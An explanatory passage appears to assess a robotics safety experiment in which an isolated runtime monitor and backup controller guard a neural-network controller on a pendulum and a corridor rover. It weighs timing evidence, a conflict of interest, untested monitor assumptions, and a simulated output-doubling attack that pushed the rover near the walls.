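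The pendulum's slowest loop, including the network's calculation, finished with only 24 microseconds to spare. But a late answer from the network need not be dangerous, because the monitor can switch to the backup controller. The safe side's own steps took less than 4 microseconds each, which is good evidence that it met its deadlines under the test conditions.

The experiment is weaker evidence that nothing on the Linux side could make the safe side miss a deadline. The slowest of 10,000 samples is not an upper bound, and the simulated attack changed the network's commands but was not designed to use up shared resources. Three of the seven researchers also have a financial stake in Accelerat, the company whose hypervisor they used.

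Isolation doesn't make the monitor's assumptions true. The pendulum's monitor checks the current state, but one bad command could carry the rod beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next state. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their tests. They also set the rover's speed limits by experiment, because its wheels slip on the corridor floor. On a different floor, the same limits might be too high.

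The rover's safety zones also relied on a speed bound, like v ≤ 15. The corridor is only about two metres wide, so large zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops. Nesti and colleagues made these zones smaller, reasoning that the network's last layer can only output speeds between −1 and 1 m/s. The simulated attack doubled the output after it had left the network. Any proof about the network's range would have remained valid, but the rover could now receive commands of up to 2 m/s. It still reached the end of the corridor, but it weaved and came close enough to the walls to trigger the speed limits.
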